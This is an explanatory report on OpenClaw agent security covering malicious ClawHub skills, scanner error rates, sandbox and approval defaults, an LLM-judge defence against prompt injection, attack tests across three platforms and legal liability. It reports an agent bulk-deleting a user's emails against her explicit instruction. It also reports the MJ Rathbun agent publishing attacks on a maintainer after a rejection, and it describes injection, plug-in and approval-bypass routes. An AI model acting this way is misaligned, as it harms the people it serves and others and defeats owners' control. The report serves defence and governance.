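A scan report from 13 May, ClawHub's *Agent Soul System* (2026), covers a skill for managing agents' SOUL.md files. ClawScan judged the skill's purpose to be coherent but gave it a "Warn" rating because of an optional web editor. The editor runs a small server on the owner's computer, and the report lists four findings about it:

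1. The server accepts changes from any web page without a password. A page the owner visits might be able to overwrite SOUL.md.
2. The agent will load those changes in later sessions, so a hostile edit could have a lasting effect.
3. According to the skill's documentation, the server starts whenever the owner logs in to Windows, without showing a window.
4. The documentation refers to a hidden launcher and an editor page that are missing from the package, so reviewers cannot check them.

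The report includes short extracts from the skill alongside its findings, which makes it much more useful than the word "Warn" alone. A reader with some programming knowledge can check that the code writes incoming text straight to SOUL.md. An edit made this way would not pass through the agent, so the model could not refuse it and it would not appear in the transcript.

The report's findings don't show whether the developer was careless or malicious. A careless developer could have written an unprotected server, but a hidden launcher and missing files would also suit an attacker. The number of findings isn't a good measure of the danger, since the first two concern the same weakness. It is also unclear whether the editor works, because ClawScan does not run the skills it reviews. The code looks for the files under a Windows account called Administrator, so it would probably fail on many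 computers.

Most of the recommendations, such as requiring a login and accepting connections only from the same machine, are for the developer. An owner who can't program can still use the skill without the editor, or choose another skill. The choice depends on how much she needs the skill and whether she trusts someone who left out the launcher.

### How often the scanners are wrong

Xiong and Zhang measured the error rates of ClawHub's three scanners. Two people with software security experience independently judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that called for human review, so a flagged skill was not necessarily malicious.

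| Scanner | Skills of concern it caught | Its flags that were right | Acceptable skills it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| Static scanner | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

A clean result therefore offers limited reassurance. Even among skills that none of the three had flagged, the reviewers thought 24.16% needed attention. The comparison is a little unfair to VirusTotal, which is designed to detect malware, not undisclosed privacy risks. The estimates apply only to 276 skills whose files had not changed since March, so the rates for the whole registry could be quite different.

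The scanners rarely flag the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one of them flagged in the May data, all three flagged only 468, according to Koc and colleagues. ClawHub would have lost more than half its skills if it had removed everything that any scanner flagged. Removing only the skills that all three flagged would have left most of the malicious ones in the registry, since SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 that ClawScan classified as malicious.

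False alarms are a problem because malicious skills are rare. On a test set that was half malicious and half harmless, about 80% of the skills that Zhao and colleagues' own scanner flagged were malicious. On ClawHub it flagged 2,473 skills, and the researchers confirmed 627, about 25% of them. The scanner mistakenly flagged under 3% of the other skills there, but there were so many of these that false alarms outnumbered real finds.

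*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports that some scanner rules repeatedly flag the normal behaviour of legitimate skills as theft. For example, they can flag a skill that reads its own access key and sends it to its own service. The library's developers publish the scan results anyway, along with a way to contest them, and tell users to read a skill before trusting it.

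### Whether public listing helped

Because ClawHub was public, Koi could examine every skill on it without asking permission. Secure Blink dates the first malicious uploads to between 27 and 29 January, and Koi finished its audit within a week. Other researchers could then use the same registry to check and extend the findings. If owners had shared skills privately, a campaign of this size could have gone on much longer before anyone saw a pattern.

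But the audit came after the skills were available to install. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the people affected, and the download numbers are unreliable because the attackers inflated them. The delay came from a decision to publish almost anything immediately. ClawHub could have scanned skills before publication from the start and still let outsiders read every one.

Ordinary users did little of the checking. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of skills had neither a star nor a comment in June, although 85.06% of the skills they could read contained signs of sensitive abilities, most often running commands or using the network. A small number of specialists did the useful checking with automated tools, and Koi used an OpenClaw agent for its audit.

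Outsiders can also see less of the registry than they could at first. ClawHub's public archive of skill files became inaccessible between March and June, and users' comments disappeared from the listing pages. The foundation has released a partly redacted copy of the skills from 31 May, but researchers studying the February attacks need a copy saved earlier.

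## Safeguards built into the software: OpenClaw 2.0, NanoClaw and a layered design

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails it was supposed to ask her about first. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, but in her much larger real inbox it began moving messages to the trash in bulk.

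Willison describes Yue's screenshot of the conversation, in which Yue asks the agent what it is doing while it runs one command after another. One command has the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The smaller loss seems more likely, because the command in the screenshot would have spared newer messages and anything on a "keep list".

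### Why the instruction did not hold

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, OpenClaw compresses the earlier conversation to make room, a process called compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the large inbox triggered compaction, during which OpenClaw lost Yue's instruction. The test inbox was probably too small to reveal the problem.

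Yue's instruction was a written rule, so it could work only while the model could read it. If she had put it in AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw reloads on every turn, it would have survived compaction. But the model could still have misread it or given more weight to something else.

An enforced rule would have worked even after the model lost the instruction. Yue's agent handled her email through a command-line program called `gog`. OpenClaw can hold any command that is not on the owner's approved list until she approves it. Under the settings in the November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an owner who chooses "Always allow" for an email search approves only that exact command in that folder, so a later delete command would need its own approval. But if she adds `gog` to the list by hand without restricting its arguments, both searches and deletions run without a prompt. Yue could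 also have given the agent read-only access to her email.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". She works on AI safety, so knowing the risks is evidently not enough to make people set up enforced rules.

### OpenClaw 2.0

Version 2.0, released six months after Yue's report, added several enforced limits but left two of the most important off by default. One is the sandbox. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that "sandboxing is off by default" and that the agent runs commands on the owner's machine without prompts.

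When an owner turns on the sandbox, its default settings run commands in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. Under these settings, commands have no network access or administrator rights and can't alter the container's system files. OpenClaw's *Configuration* also lists the browser, scheduled tasks and Discord among the tools that a sandboxed agent can't use unless the owner changes the settings. If an agent tries to use the sandbox and none is available, the command fails instead of running on the owner's machine. Owners can still allow particular tools to run "elevated", which means outside the sandbox.

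The other limit is command approval. In May, OpenClaw described running commands without approval, or "YOLO mode", as the default, and the November documentation has the same default. An owner can choose among five modes, from blocking every command to allowing all of them. The `ask` mode sends unfamiliar commands to the owner. The `auto` mode sends them to an automated reviewer, which can allow a command once, refuse it or ask a human. If a command needs the owner's approval and the owner can't be reached, OpenClaw refuses it by default.

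OpenClaw's approval system now has some protection against attempts to get around it. OpenClaw cancels a command if the program it would run has changed since the owner approved it, which addresses a kind of flaw researchers found earlier in the year. On a Mac, it blocks its own mouse and keyboard control while an approval is pending, so an agent can't use them to click "Allow". This block doesn't cover browser automation or other companies' automation software. *OpenClawが事実上の「2.0」にアップデート*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that owners can approve a recurring operation once, and that OpenClaw asks again if the job changes.

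Version 2.0 also changed how OpenClaw stores secrets such as access keys. According to @IT, people can enter a protected secret but not read it back, and an owner can limit it to named servers. A planted instruction to send a Stripe key to a stranger's server should then fail. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register, reports that OpenClaw does not encrypt the stored secrets. Anyone who copies the disk could read them. Encryption would help less against malware on a running machine, because OpenClaw has to unlock the keys by itself to do scheduled work at night.

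ClawBeat's summary also criticises the sandbox for being off by default, which OpenClaw's documentation confirms. Both complaints are fair, though the headline is harsher than either. The release fixed some earlier problems. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the new setup program blocks network installations that would expose an instance without a password or other login. This check would have prevented some of the exposed instances that security companies counted in the spring.

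Shared sessions, the main new feature for teams, let several people work with one agent. The owner decides whether each person can read, suggest changes, work on a draft or take part directly. Help Net Security stresses that these controls are not a security boundary. ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026) likewise reports that the release is ready for one person or one team, but not for a service whose customers must be kept apart. In May, OpenClaw still assumed a single trusted operator, but by July it had widened this to "a team whose members trust each other".

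In October, OpenClaw's *Security* claimed that the software "ships with conservative defaults", citing the rules about who can reach an agent. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine, most chat services give an unknown sender a pairing code instead of passing on the message, and only approved groups can use the agent. These defaults are cautious, but they limit who can give the agent orders, so they did not protect Yue, who was the owner. The defaults for what a running agent may do are permissive.

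The foundation has since announced a separate product with stricter safeguards. IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise* describes it as a free, open-source platform with hard boundaries between users, sandboxing, fine-grained permissions and central control of a company's agents. OpenAI started the project and handed it to the foundation, which considers it ready for internal pilot projects but not yet for a full release. According to the foundation, many IT departments ban agent platforms. The product might persuade them to lift those bans, but it does little for someone running one agent on a spare laptop.

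### NanoClaw and the price of a container

NanoClaw, a smaller open agent framework, is designed to normally run its agents inside containers, which OpenClaw offers as an option. Inside the container, an agent can access only the folders its owner has shared with it. If instructions in a stranger's email lead the agent to search the disk for passwords, it can search only those folders. The operating system enforces this limit whatever the model outputs.

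Running an agent in a container is less convenient for the owner. An agent that can reach the whole machine can use every program and browser login already on it. In a container, the owner has to share each folder, install each program again and supply each password the agent needs. If she forgets something, the task fails, perhaps during a scheduled job overnight. Every exception she adds also makes the container less protective.

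Making isolation comfortable for users takes a lot of work. To deploy OpenClaw across an organisation, developers at the United Nations University (UNU) built an isolated browser for every workspace, a preview of the web applications that users' agents make, and a portal where users can add their own access keys. They did this without creating a separate version of OpenClaw. Most individual owners could not do the same, so they would have to accept either the restrictions or the risk.

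A container also can't protect an account that the agent is supposed to use. Yue's agent needed a network connection to read her email, and with that connection and full access to Gmail, it could have emptied her inbox just as quickly from inside a container. MJ Rathbun's sandbox didn't protect Scott Shambaugh either.

Nvidia's NemoClaw tries to limit an agent's access to the network as well as to files. According to Nvidia's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls*, the agent can write to only two folders, and NemoClaw blocks connections to any server not on an approved list and prompts the owner to allow or refuse them. For example, an agent could be allowed to reach Gmail but not a server that an attacker had just set up. A server on the approved list can still receive a harmful request, although Nvidia describes the result as "comprehensive" security.

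### Four layers, and a model that checks the agent

In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) proposes combining four kinds of enforced rule, so that if an attack gets past one, another may still stop it. Ge also compares the design with OpenClaw's code from 5 March 2026.

| Layer | How it works | Ge's rating of OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Execution sandbox | The operating system limits the files, networks and programs the agent can reach | Partial, because the sandbox was optional |
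| Intent verification | A separate model compares each risky action with the original task and allows or blocks it | None |
| Authorisation between agents | Each agent gets a short-lived permission for its own subtask, and messages between agents carry a signature | None |
| Audit log | The software records every action in a log that nobody can edit or delete | Partial, because an agent could alter the logs |

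The rating for intent verification seems too harsh, because OpenClaw already had command approvals at the time, although an owner had to turn them on. The other gaps match what researchers found elsewhere. The third layer addresses the problem described in the Trail of Bits audit, where a colleague's limits disappear when one session passes a task to another. The fourth would give an investigator a record that a compromised agent could not rewrite.

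Intent verification is the most original part and the most thoroughly tested by Ge. Suppose the task is to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page leads the agent to request a command that uploads the owner's files. A second language model, the judge, receives the original task and the proposed command. Since uploading files has nothing to do with summarising a page, the judge should answer "block", and the software then stops the command.

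Ge tested this on 1,081 sample actions, in Chinese and in a machine translation into English. The samples included prompt injections, false entries in a shared knowledge base and malicious add-ons. Five language models acting as judges caught 93.0% to 98.5% of the prompt injections and false entries, while simpler programs that only compare the meaning of two texts caught fewer than 10%. Malicious add-ons were harder to catch. The judges that didn't also block too many harmless actions caught 75% to 94% of them.

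False alarms are the main difficulty. The best single local model caught 98% of the malicious actions but also blocked about 10% to 20% of the harmless ones. Two judges in sequence, one local and one in the cloud, did better, catching about 92% and wrongly blocking 1.9% to 6.7%. Even at those rates, false alarms would outnumber real ones because attacks are rare. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions were malicious, the two judges would stop about 92 of them and between about 190 and 660 harmless ones. Most owners face far fewer attacks than that, so nearly all their alarms would be false.

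In a separate test of all four layers on 100 samples, the system caught 96% of attacks and typically took just under a second per action, nearly all of it due to the judge. The prototype used simpler versions of the sandbox and the log than the design calls for. Ge also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the judge. An attacker who did could write an injection aimed at both models.

The samples were attacks, so the test doesn't show how the judge would handle an accidental error like the one in Yue's inbox. In principle it should do well, provided the software kept her original request outside the agent's compressed conversation. The judge could then have compared her instruction to wait with the agent's command to trash everything. In OpenClaw's `auto` mode, software now similarly enforces an automated reviewer's decisions. The agent can't ignore these as easily as a line in SOUL.md,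 but the protection depends on the reviewer's judgement.

### The same attacks on three platforms

Ge's study tested a design on prepared samples, whereas *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on working software. In June, the researchers ran 406 attacks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and the security-focused SeClaw, each with five models. They did not test NanoClaw.

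The researchers put marked passwords and keys in each agent's workspace. After each attack, they checked nine places where a secret could leak, such as the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. The method is objective and easy to repeat, but it is designed to detect leaks, so an agent that destroyed the owner's files without revealing a marked secret would presumably pass.

Across the 15 combinations of platform and model, between 20% and 70% of attacks succeeded. With GPT-5.4, moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw cut the rate from 70% to 22%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was about 22% on every platform, so the extra defences made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash improved only slightly on SeClaw, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse at resisting two of the four kinds of attack. An owner who relied on the GPT-5.4 result alone would expect too much from changing platforms.

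Part of SeClaw's advantage came from missing features. It can't load plug-ins packaged with a skill, so an attack that depends on one fails, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge. Removing a dangerous feature is a good defence for someone who doesn't need it, but it also limits what the agent can do. In an earlier test by Li, Hu and colleagues, SeClaw finished considerably fewer legitimate tasks than OpenClaw.

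Malicious plug-ins succeeded every time on platforms that still loaded them without extra protection, whichever model the agent used. Plug-ins run inside OpenClaw's own program, so the model cannot block them. Since a test release in March, described in the release notes *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, OpenClaw has blocked the installation of plug-ins that its scanner flags as dangerous, but an owner can override the block by adding `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` to the command.

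### Controls for drift

Sandboxes and approvals limit an agent's actions, but configuration drift needs other measures because the harm may begin when the agent makes a permitted edit to a text file.

| Measure | Source of change it addresses | Has anyone tested it? | How an owner could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Owner, agent and outside content, but only after the change | Apparently not for drift | Stop saving versions or delete the history |
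| Display of changes | The same three | Apparently not for drift | Close or ignore the display |
| Owner approval for edits to identity files | The agent, including edits prompted by outside content | Yes, as a written rule under attack | Delete the rule or restore the agent's right to edit |
| Fixed limits kept apart from personality | The agent and outside content | Yes, in a research prototype under attack | Change the policy or the code |
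| Restoring an earlier version | Any of the three | One small experiment | Delete the saved copies or never use them |

OpenClaw sets up a git history for new workspaces, but an agent that can run any command on the machine can also rewrite a history stored there. The history would be more trustworthy if a program saved a version after every change and kept a copy where the agent couldn't reach it.

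A change history helps only if owners look at it, and OpenClaw 2.0 has a panel that displays changes recorded in git, according to ETV Bharat. The panel also shows the status of proposed code changes and automated tests, so it seems meant mainly for programming projects and may not draw an owner's attention to a new line in SOUL.md. A separate command, `openclaw security audit`, warns owners when their security settings have drifted. It could detect that an agent has become reachable from the internet, but it has no obvious way to detect that an agent has become more quarrelsome.

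Requiring approval is more forceful, but the written rule that Wang, Tu and colleagues tested stopped nearly all legitimate edits as well as most hostile ones. OpenClaw's sandbox offers an enforced alternative. An owner can give a sandboxed agent read-only access to its workspace, so that it can read SOUL.md but not change it. This setting covers the whole workspace, so the agent presumably can't update its memory files either. Locking only SOUL.md and AGENTS.md would be more practical for most people.

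Version 2.0 has moved partly in the opposite direction by giving agents more ways to learn on their own. One new feature, "dreaming", uses a model in the background to sort through memories and promote some to long-term storage. @IT reports that dreaming records where each memory came from and writes the results to a "Dream Diary". Another feature lets the agent pick up reusable lessons automatically, but it changes skills the owner wrote only if she accepts a proposal or has allowed such changes in the settings. This approval rule could sensibly extend to SOUL.md.

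Fixed limits work best when the agent's personality file can't change them. MJ Rathbun's limits were in the same file as its combative personality, and the agent could rewrite both. OpenClaw's approval settings are a better model because they are in a database outside the workspace. If the owner has chosen to require approval, an agent that rewrites its whole personality still has to ask before running a command. ZoneClaw, which keeps a fixed policy in a separate zone, is the best evidence for this approach. Some limits don't fit in a settings file, because software can't enforce "be fair to people who disagree with you" as easily as it can block a publishing command.

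If other safeguards fail, an owner can restore an earlier version. OpenClaw announced full backups in *v2026.10.1*, which should make this easier than finding individual files in a git history. A full restoration would also replace the agent's memory, which Tallam's experiment left in place, but the owner would lose any useful memories formed since the backup. She should also avoid restoring old approval settings because, according to OpenClaw's documentation, this brings back permissions she has since withdrawn.

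The tests of approval and fixed limits used deliberate attacks. Slow drift, such as an agent adding one reasonable-looking line a week for months, remains largely unmeasured.

### Whom the defaults protect

OpenClaw openly lets owners turn off nearly all of these safeguards. The command `openclaw exec-policy preset yolo` turns off ordinary approval prompts on the owner's machine. Owners can't change a few limits in the settings. For example, no option lets them share certain password and system folders with the sandbox. But the licence allows owners to delete that check from the code, and those who can't program could ask the agent to do it.

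Defaults therefore cannot stop an owner who is determined to misuse an agent, but they can help people who never open the settings, who are probably most owners. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) reports the concern that average users are unlikely to understand the risks. It also reports that the same access makes these agents both interesting and dangerous.

OpenClaw's makers have a serious case for permissive defaults. The announcement of version 2.0 describes an owner whose brother messages her to ask which iPad she bought for their father. She tells her agent to find the answer and send it to him, and it does. The agent needs access to her email and messages, but it could not connect to either with the sandbox's standard settings. If she had to approve each step, the agent would save her little or no effort over looking up the receipt herself. The announcement argues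 that people should have software they can "shape around your life and work, and actually own". Owners also differ, and a foundation can't know which of them keep anything valuable on the machine.

The same freedom has made much of the security work possible. NemoClaw, SeClaw and ZoneClaw all build on OpenClaw, and UNU could add its own isolation without asking permission. Users of a closed agent usually have to wait for the company to add such protection.

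Strict defaults can also backfire, because a default that most people turn off protects fewer of them than a milder one they keep. Early in 2026, many people whose connection was blocked changed the setting named in the error message. An owner who faces twenty approval prompts on her first day may well look up the `yolo` command, which turns off approvals entirely.

Still, defaults that are too strict are easier to correct than defaults that are too loose. An experienced owner can loosen them in a minute, but a beginner who has never heard of the sandbox won't turn it on, and may learn about it only after losing something. This favours stricter defaults, but only for a short list of actions. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md already asks the agent to confirm before destructive actions that the user did not request. The software could enforce a similar rule by holding commands that delete in bulk,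 spend money or rewrite SOUL.md until the owner approves them, and letting the rest through. The brother would still hear about the iPad, and Yue could have stopped the deletions from her phone.

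## Rules set by maintainers, employers, model providers and governments

An owner can switch off nearly every safeguard in OpenClaw, but her agent still depends on others. It may need a project to accept its code, a website to host its posts, a company to run its model, or an employer to allow it on a work computer. Any of them can refuse whether or not the owner agrees, though each controls only a small part of what the agent does.

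### What a project can require of contributors

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* bars agents from opening issues, submitting code or commenting on the project's GitHub pages and forum. People may use AI to understand the existing code, get ideas or proofread their comments, but not to take on problems they couldn't solve without it or submit output they don't fully understand. Each pull request has a section for disclosing any use of AI. The maintainers close AI-generated pull requests for the "good first issues" they reserve for newcomers. They may also ban people whose use of AI harms the project, or report them to GitHub.

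The rule's main benefit is saving maintainers time. They can close an agent's request without reviewing the code or justifying each refusal. Because contributors must understand their code, someone should also be able to answer questions during the review and repair the code if it breaks later.

The rule cannot stop an agent from submitting code or reacting badly to a rejection. Matplotlib already required a human in the loop when MJ Rathbun submitted its code, and the agent responded to the rejection on its own blog, where matplotlib's rules did not apply. An agent can also leave the disclosure section blank or fill it in falsely. MJ Rathbun was easy to spot, but a quieter agent using its owner's name might not be. The guide allows maintainers to reject low-value contributions that they "believe are AI generated", so they will sometimes be guessing, and could turn away a beginner who writes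 stiffly by mistake.

Other projects set different limits. NumPy's *AI Policy* makes contributors responsible for their code however they produced it, and requires them to understand it, explain it and disclose any AI assistance. The Carpentries, which teach programming to researchers, ban contributions by agents, except for their own automated workflows. NumPy's rule is easier to check because a reviewer can ask the contributor about the code, although the contributor's agent could write a good answer.

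### What GitHub can block

GitHub has given maintainers settings that enforce some limits on contributions. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced in February that projects could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) reports that GitHub added a way to limit open pull requests from outside users in June. At the end of that month, GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced that projects could also let only collaborators create issues.

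Accepting pull requests only from collaborators would have blocked MJ Rathbun's, but also those from the newcomers for whom Shambaugh had set the task aside. Limiting how many requests each contributor can have open is less restrictive, because it barely affects a person with one patch but slows down an agent that sends dozens.

GitHub can also suspend any user at any time, with or without a reason or a warning, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *GitHub Terms of Service* (2026). Under GitHub's terms, a human must create each account and is responsible for everything that happens under it. A 2024 copy of the terms permits "machine accounts" for automated tasks if a person accepts the terms for the account and is responsible for its actions. The address in Shambaugh's post shows that GitHub also hosted MJ Rathbun's blog, so it could have removed the attack as well as the account.

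But suspension usually comes after the harm, and an owner can open a new account with another email address or move the blog to her own server. Removing an account can also make it harder to investigate what happened, which is why Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave MJ Rathbun's account online.

### What model providers can refuse

A provider can train its model to refuse harmful requests and can close the accounts of customers who misuse it. But the best-known disputes between providers and OpenClaw users have been about money.

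In February, Google restricted access to Antigravity, its coding platform, for some people who had connected OpenClaw to it. According to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users*, Google said they had used the connection to get more output from its Gemini models, which overwhelmed the service for other customers. Some users claimed they had lost access to their Google accounts. *WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, quotes terms that specifically list using OpenClaw with an Antigravity login as grounds for terminating an account. Google later said it was automatically lifting such bans.

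Anthropic has changed its position several times on whether Claude subscriptions cover use through third-party apps. The Next Web (2026) reports that from 4 April, subscriptions no longer covered use through OpenClaw. Users had to pay separately, and some faced costs up to 50 times higher. In May, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described a plan to restore support through a separate monthly credit, but Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that use of third-party apps still counts towards a subscription's ordinary limits. An update on 7 October added credits for developers to some plans but did not change this.

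Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* sets stricter terms. Outside developers may not offer a Claude login in their own applications, send users' requests through the users' own subscriptions, or store their login details. Anthropic may enforce these terms without notice.

OpenClaw's *Anthropic* page describes two ways to connect to Claude. An owner can pay per use with an access key, or OpenClaw can pass requests to a copy of Claude Code where she is already logged in, without reading the login details itself. The page also explains how to save a subscription token in OpenClaw, which is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's terms. An owner who relies on a saved token therefore depends on Anthropic's tolerance, and OpenClaw warns that Anthropic can change its billing and usage limits at any time.

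These rules would do little to stop a harmful agent. An owner could lose access for running harmless errands through a login the rules don't allow, while someone paying per request could run an abusive agent until the provider noticed. MJ Rathbun's owner made it less likely that a provider would notice by splitting the work among several of them.

A ban by one provider is also easy to get around. An owner can switch models with a single command, and OpenClaw's June documentation listed subscription options from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* notes that OpenClaw can also run entirely offline with a model on the owner's machine. That may require expensive hardware or a less capable model, but no company can then see the requests or cut off access. Shambaugh writes that the major AI companies' safety filters "won't help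 us with open-source models running on people's personal computers". A model with public weights may still refuse some requests, but other people can train it not to.

### Employers and China's restrictions

Employers have more control than most outsiders because they own the computers and work accounts. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted government agencies, state-owned companies and banks from using OpenClaw on office computers, partly because they were concerned about data being leaked or deleted without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that agencies and state companies warned staff not to install it on office devices.

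Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. In February, thousands of people had attended an OpenClaw training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission. This local support doesn't necessarily conflict with the restrictions, since a government can want companies to develop a technology while keeping it away from bank records and official files. But the restrictions protect only the offices they cover, and local support probably increases the number of OpenClaw instances elsewhere.

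Bans by employers outside China are harder to confirm. The foundation says many IT departments ban agent platforms, but it names none of those departments. Walt Powell, a security adviser at the IT company CDW, thinks OpenClaw is probably already in use at any organisation that allows experiments with AI, often because developers installed it without a formal review. He says corporate AI platforms usually come with company logins, central activity records and approved connections, whereas OpenClaw has only the controls of the machine it runs on.

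A written ban therefore works only if the employer can also control what its staff install. Even then, an employee could connect an agent on her own laptop to her work email unless the employer restricts which devices and programs can open the account. Jamieson O'Reilly, who found unprotected instances early in the year and now advises OpenClaw on security, told the magazine's podcast that he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unfettered access to his business.

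### How the OpenClaw Foundation works

The foundation is the closest thing OpenClaw has to a central authority. OpenClaw's announcement names ten initial employees, six in engineering and four in operations. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company and OpenAI are also major donors. Red Hat contributes a team that includes a core maintainer, and Tencent's security staff have a direct channel for sharing vulnerability reports.

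The announcement gives no donation amounts. As an American charity, the foundation will normally have to make public its annual tax return, which lists its income and spending, but it can usually withhold donors' names.

The foundation provides funding, staff and what it calls good governance, and it convenes councils on agent identity, agent profiles, testing and business use. It says it wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", open to every model and company. But the announcement describes no procedure for overruling Steinberger, who still makes the technical decisions while working for one of those companies. Users who disagree with him can argue, stay on an older version or start a fork.

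Maintainers sort reports using the foundation's security policy, the SECURITY.md file. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told Infosecurity Magazine that in early 2026 the project had no public bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. She counted eight critical vulnerabilities in six weeks. A bounty might have attracted more skilled researchers, but most "critical" reports were already turning out to be invalid, and it might also have attracted more people hoping for easy money.

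The foundation's direct powers stop at the official code, the default settings and the listings on ClawHub.

### What European law requires

Article 2(12) of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve practices banned by Article 5, or are covered by the transparency duties in Article 50. OpenClaw's MIT licence should bring it within the exemption. It is debatable whether the framework counts as an AI system by itself, since a separate model produces the output.

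The exemption also depends on how people use the software. If a recruitment company set up an OpenClaw agent to rank job applicants, the system would probably be high-risk. The company would then take on a provider's duties under Article 25, because it had chosen the high-risk use. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

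Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent's owner knows it is AI, but a landlord who receives its email may not. The text leaves some doubt about whether a general-purpose framework must be designed to inform everyone an agent might contact. The Act places no duties on private individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so it would probably have done little about the agent MJ Rathbun if its owner was running it as a hobby.

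A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847), sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Manufacturers have the heaviest duties. Article 24 sets lighter duties for an "open-source software steward", and the foundation appears to meet that definition.

| Part of the definition | The OpenClaw Foundation |
|---|---|
| A legal person | It is an American non-profit |
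| Not the product's manufacturer | It gives OpenClaw away and relies on donations, though selling a version could change this |
| Provides systematic, sustained support for developing specific open-source products | It employs developers and exists to look after OpenClaw |
| The products are intended for commercial activities | Microsoft and Nvidia build on OpenClaw, and the foundation works with companies on deploying it |
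| Ensures that the products remain viable | It provides funding, maintainers and infrastructure |

A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with the authorities and give them its documentation when they have grounds to request it. It must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development, and serious security incidents if they affect the systems it provides for development.

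Manufacturers have had to make such reports since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours of learning about an exploited vulnerability. Article 24 has no early starting date, so on a plain reading stewards' duties begin on 11 December 2027 with most of the regulation. Authorities can then order a steward to correct its failings but cannot fine it. They may find it hard to enforce an order against an organisation based in the United States.

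OpenClaw has a security policy and publishes its advisories, so it has started on these duties. The regulation might lead to faster warnings and better fixes, but it doesn't require private owners to install updates, and it has no rules about what they write in SOUL.md.

### Who answers for an anonymous owner's agent

An agent is not a legal person, so anyone it harms has to seek compensation from people or companies, most obviously the agent's owner. GitHub's terms make the account holder responsible, and a negligence claim would be reasonable against someone who let an agent publish without review and told it not to ask. Shambaugh points out that MJ Rathbun's owner never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

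MJ Rathbun argued against this view in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes, claiming that an owner who gives guidance only after an incident is less responsible than one who urges restraint beforehand. This seems backwards, because failing to set limits in advance is a large part of what an owner could be blamed for. MJ Rathbun also asked what an owner can do to an autonomous agent beyond changing its prompt. An owner can take away its accounts, require approval for its posts or shut it down.

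MJ Rathbun's owner eventually shut the agent down. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the owner deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, leaving its internal structure "unrecoverable". Unless someone kept a copy, the deletion probably also destroyed the transcripts that could have shown whether the owner ordered the attack.

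A victim would first have to identify the owner. In the United States, people can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order a website to hand over information about an account. But GitHub's 2024 terms made a real name optional for ordinary accounts, so the company might have little more than an email address and connection records. A model provider is more likely to have payment details.

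A lawsuit could fail even if the victim knows whom to sue. To win a defamation case, an American victim generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault for publishing a false statement of fact. A court might treat accusations of ego and insecurity as opinion, but the invented facts in the posts would give a victim a stronger case.

Other defendants would be harder to hold liable:

- **The website.** American law generally protects sites such as GitHub from liability for what their users publish.
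- **The foundation.** The MIT licence disclaims liability. That may not bind a stranger who never used the software, but he would still have to show that a fault in OpenClaw caused the harm, which would be difficult if the owner had written a combative SOUL.md.
- **The model provider.** Its model produced the words, but courts have had little opportunity to decide how far a provider is responsible for what a customer's agent publishes.

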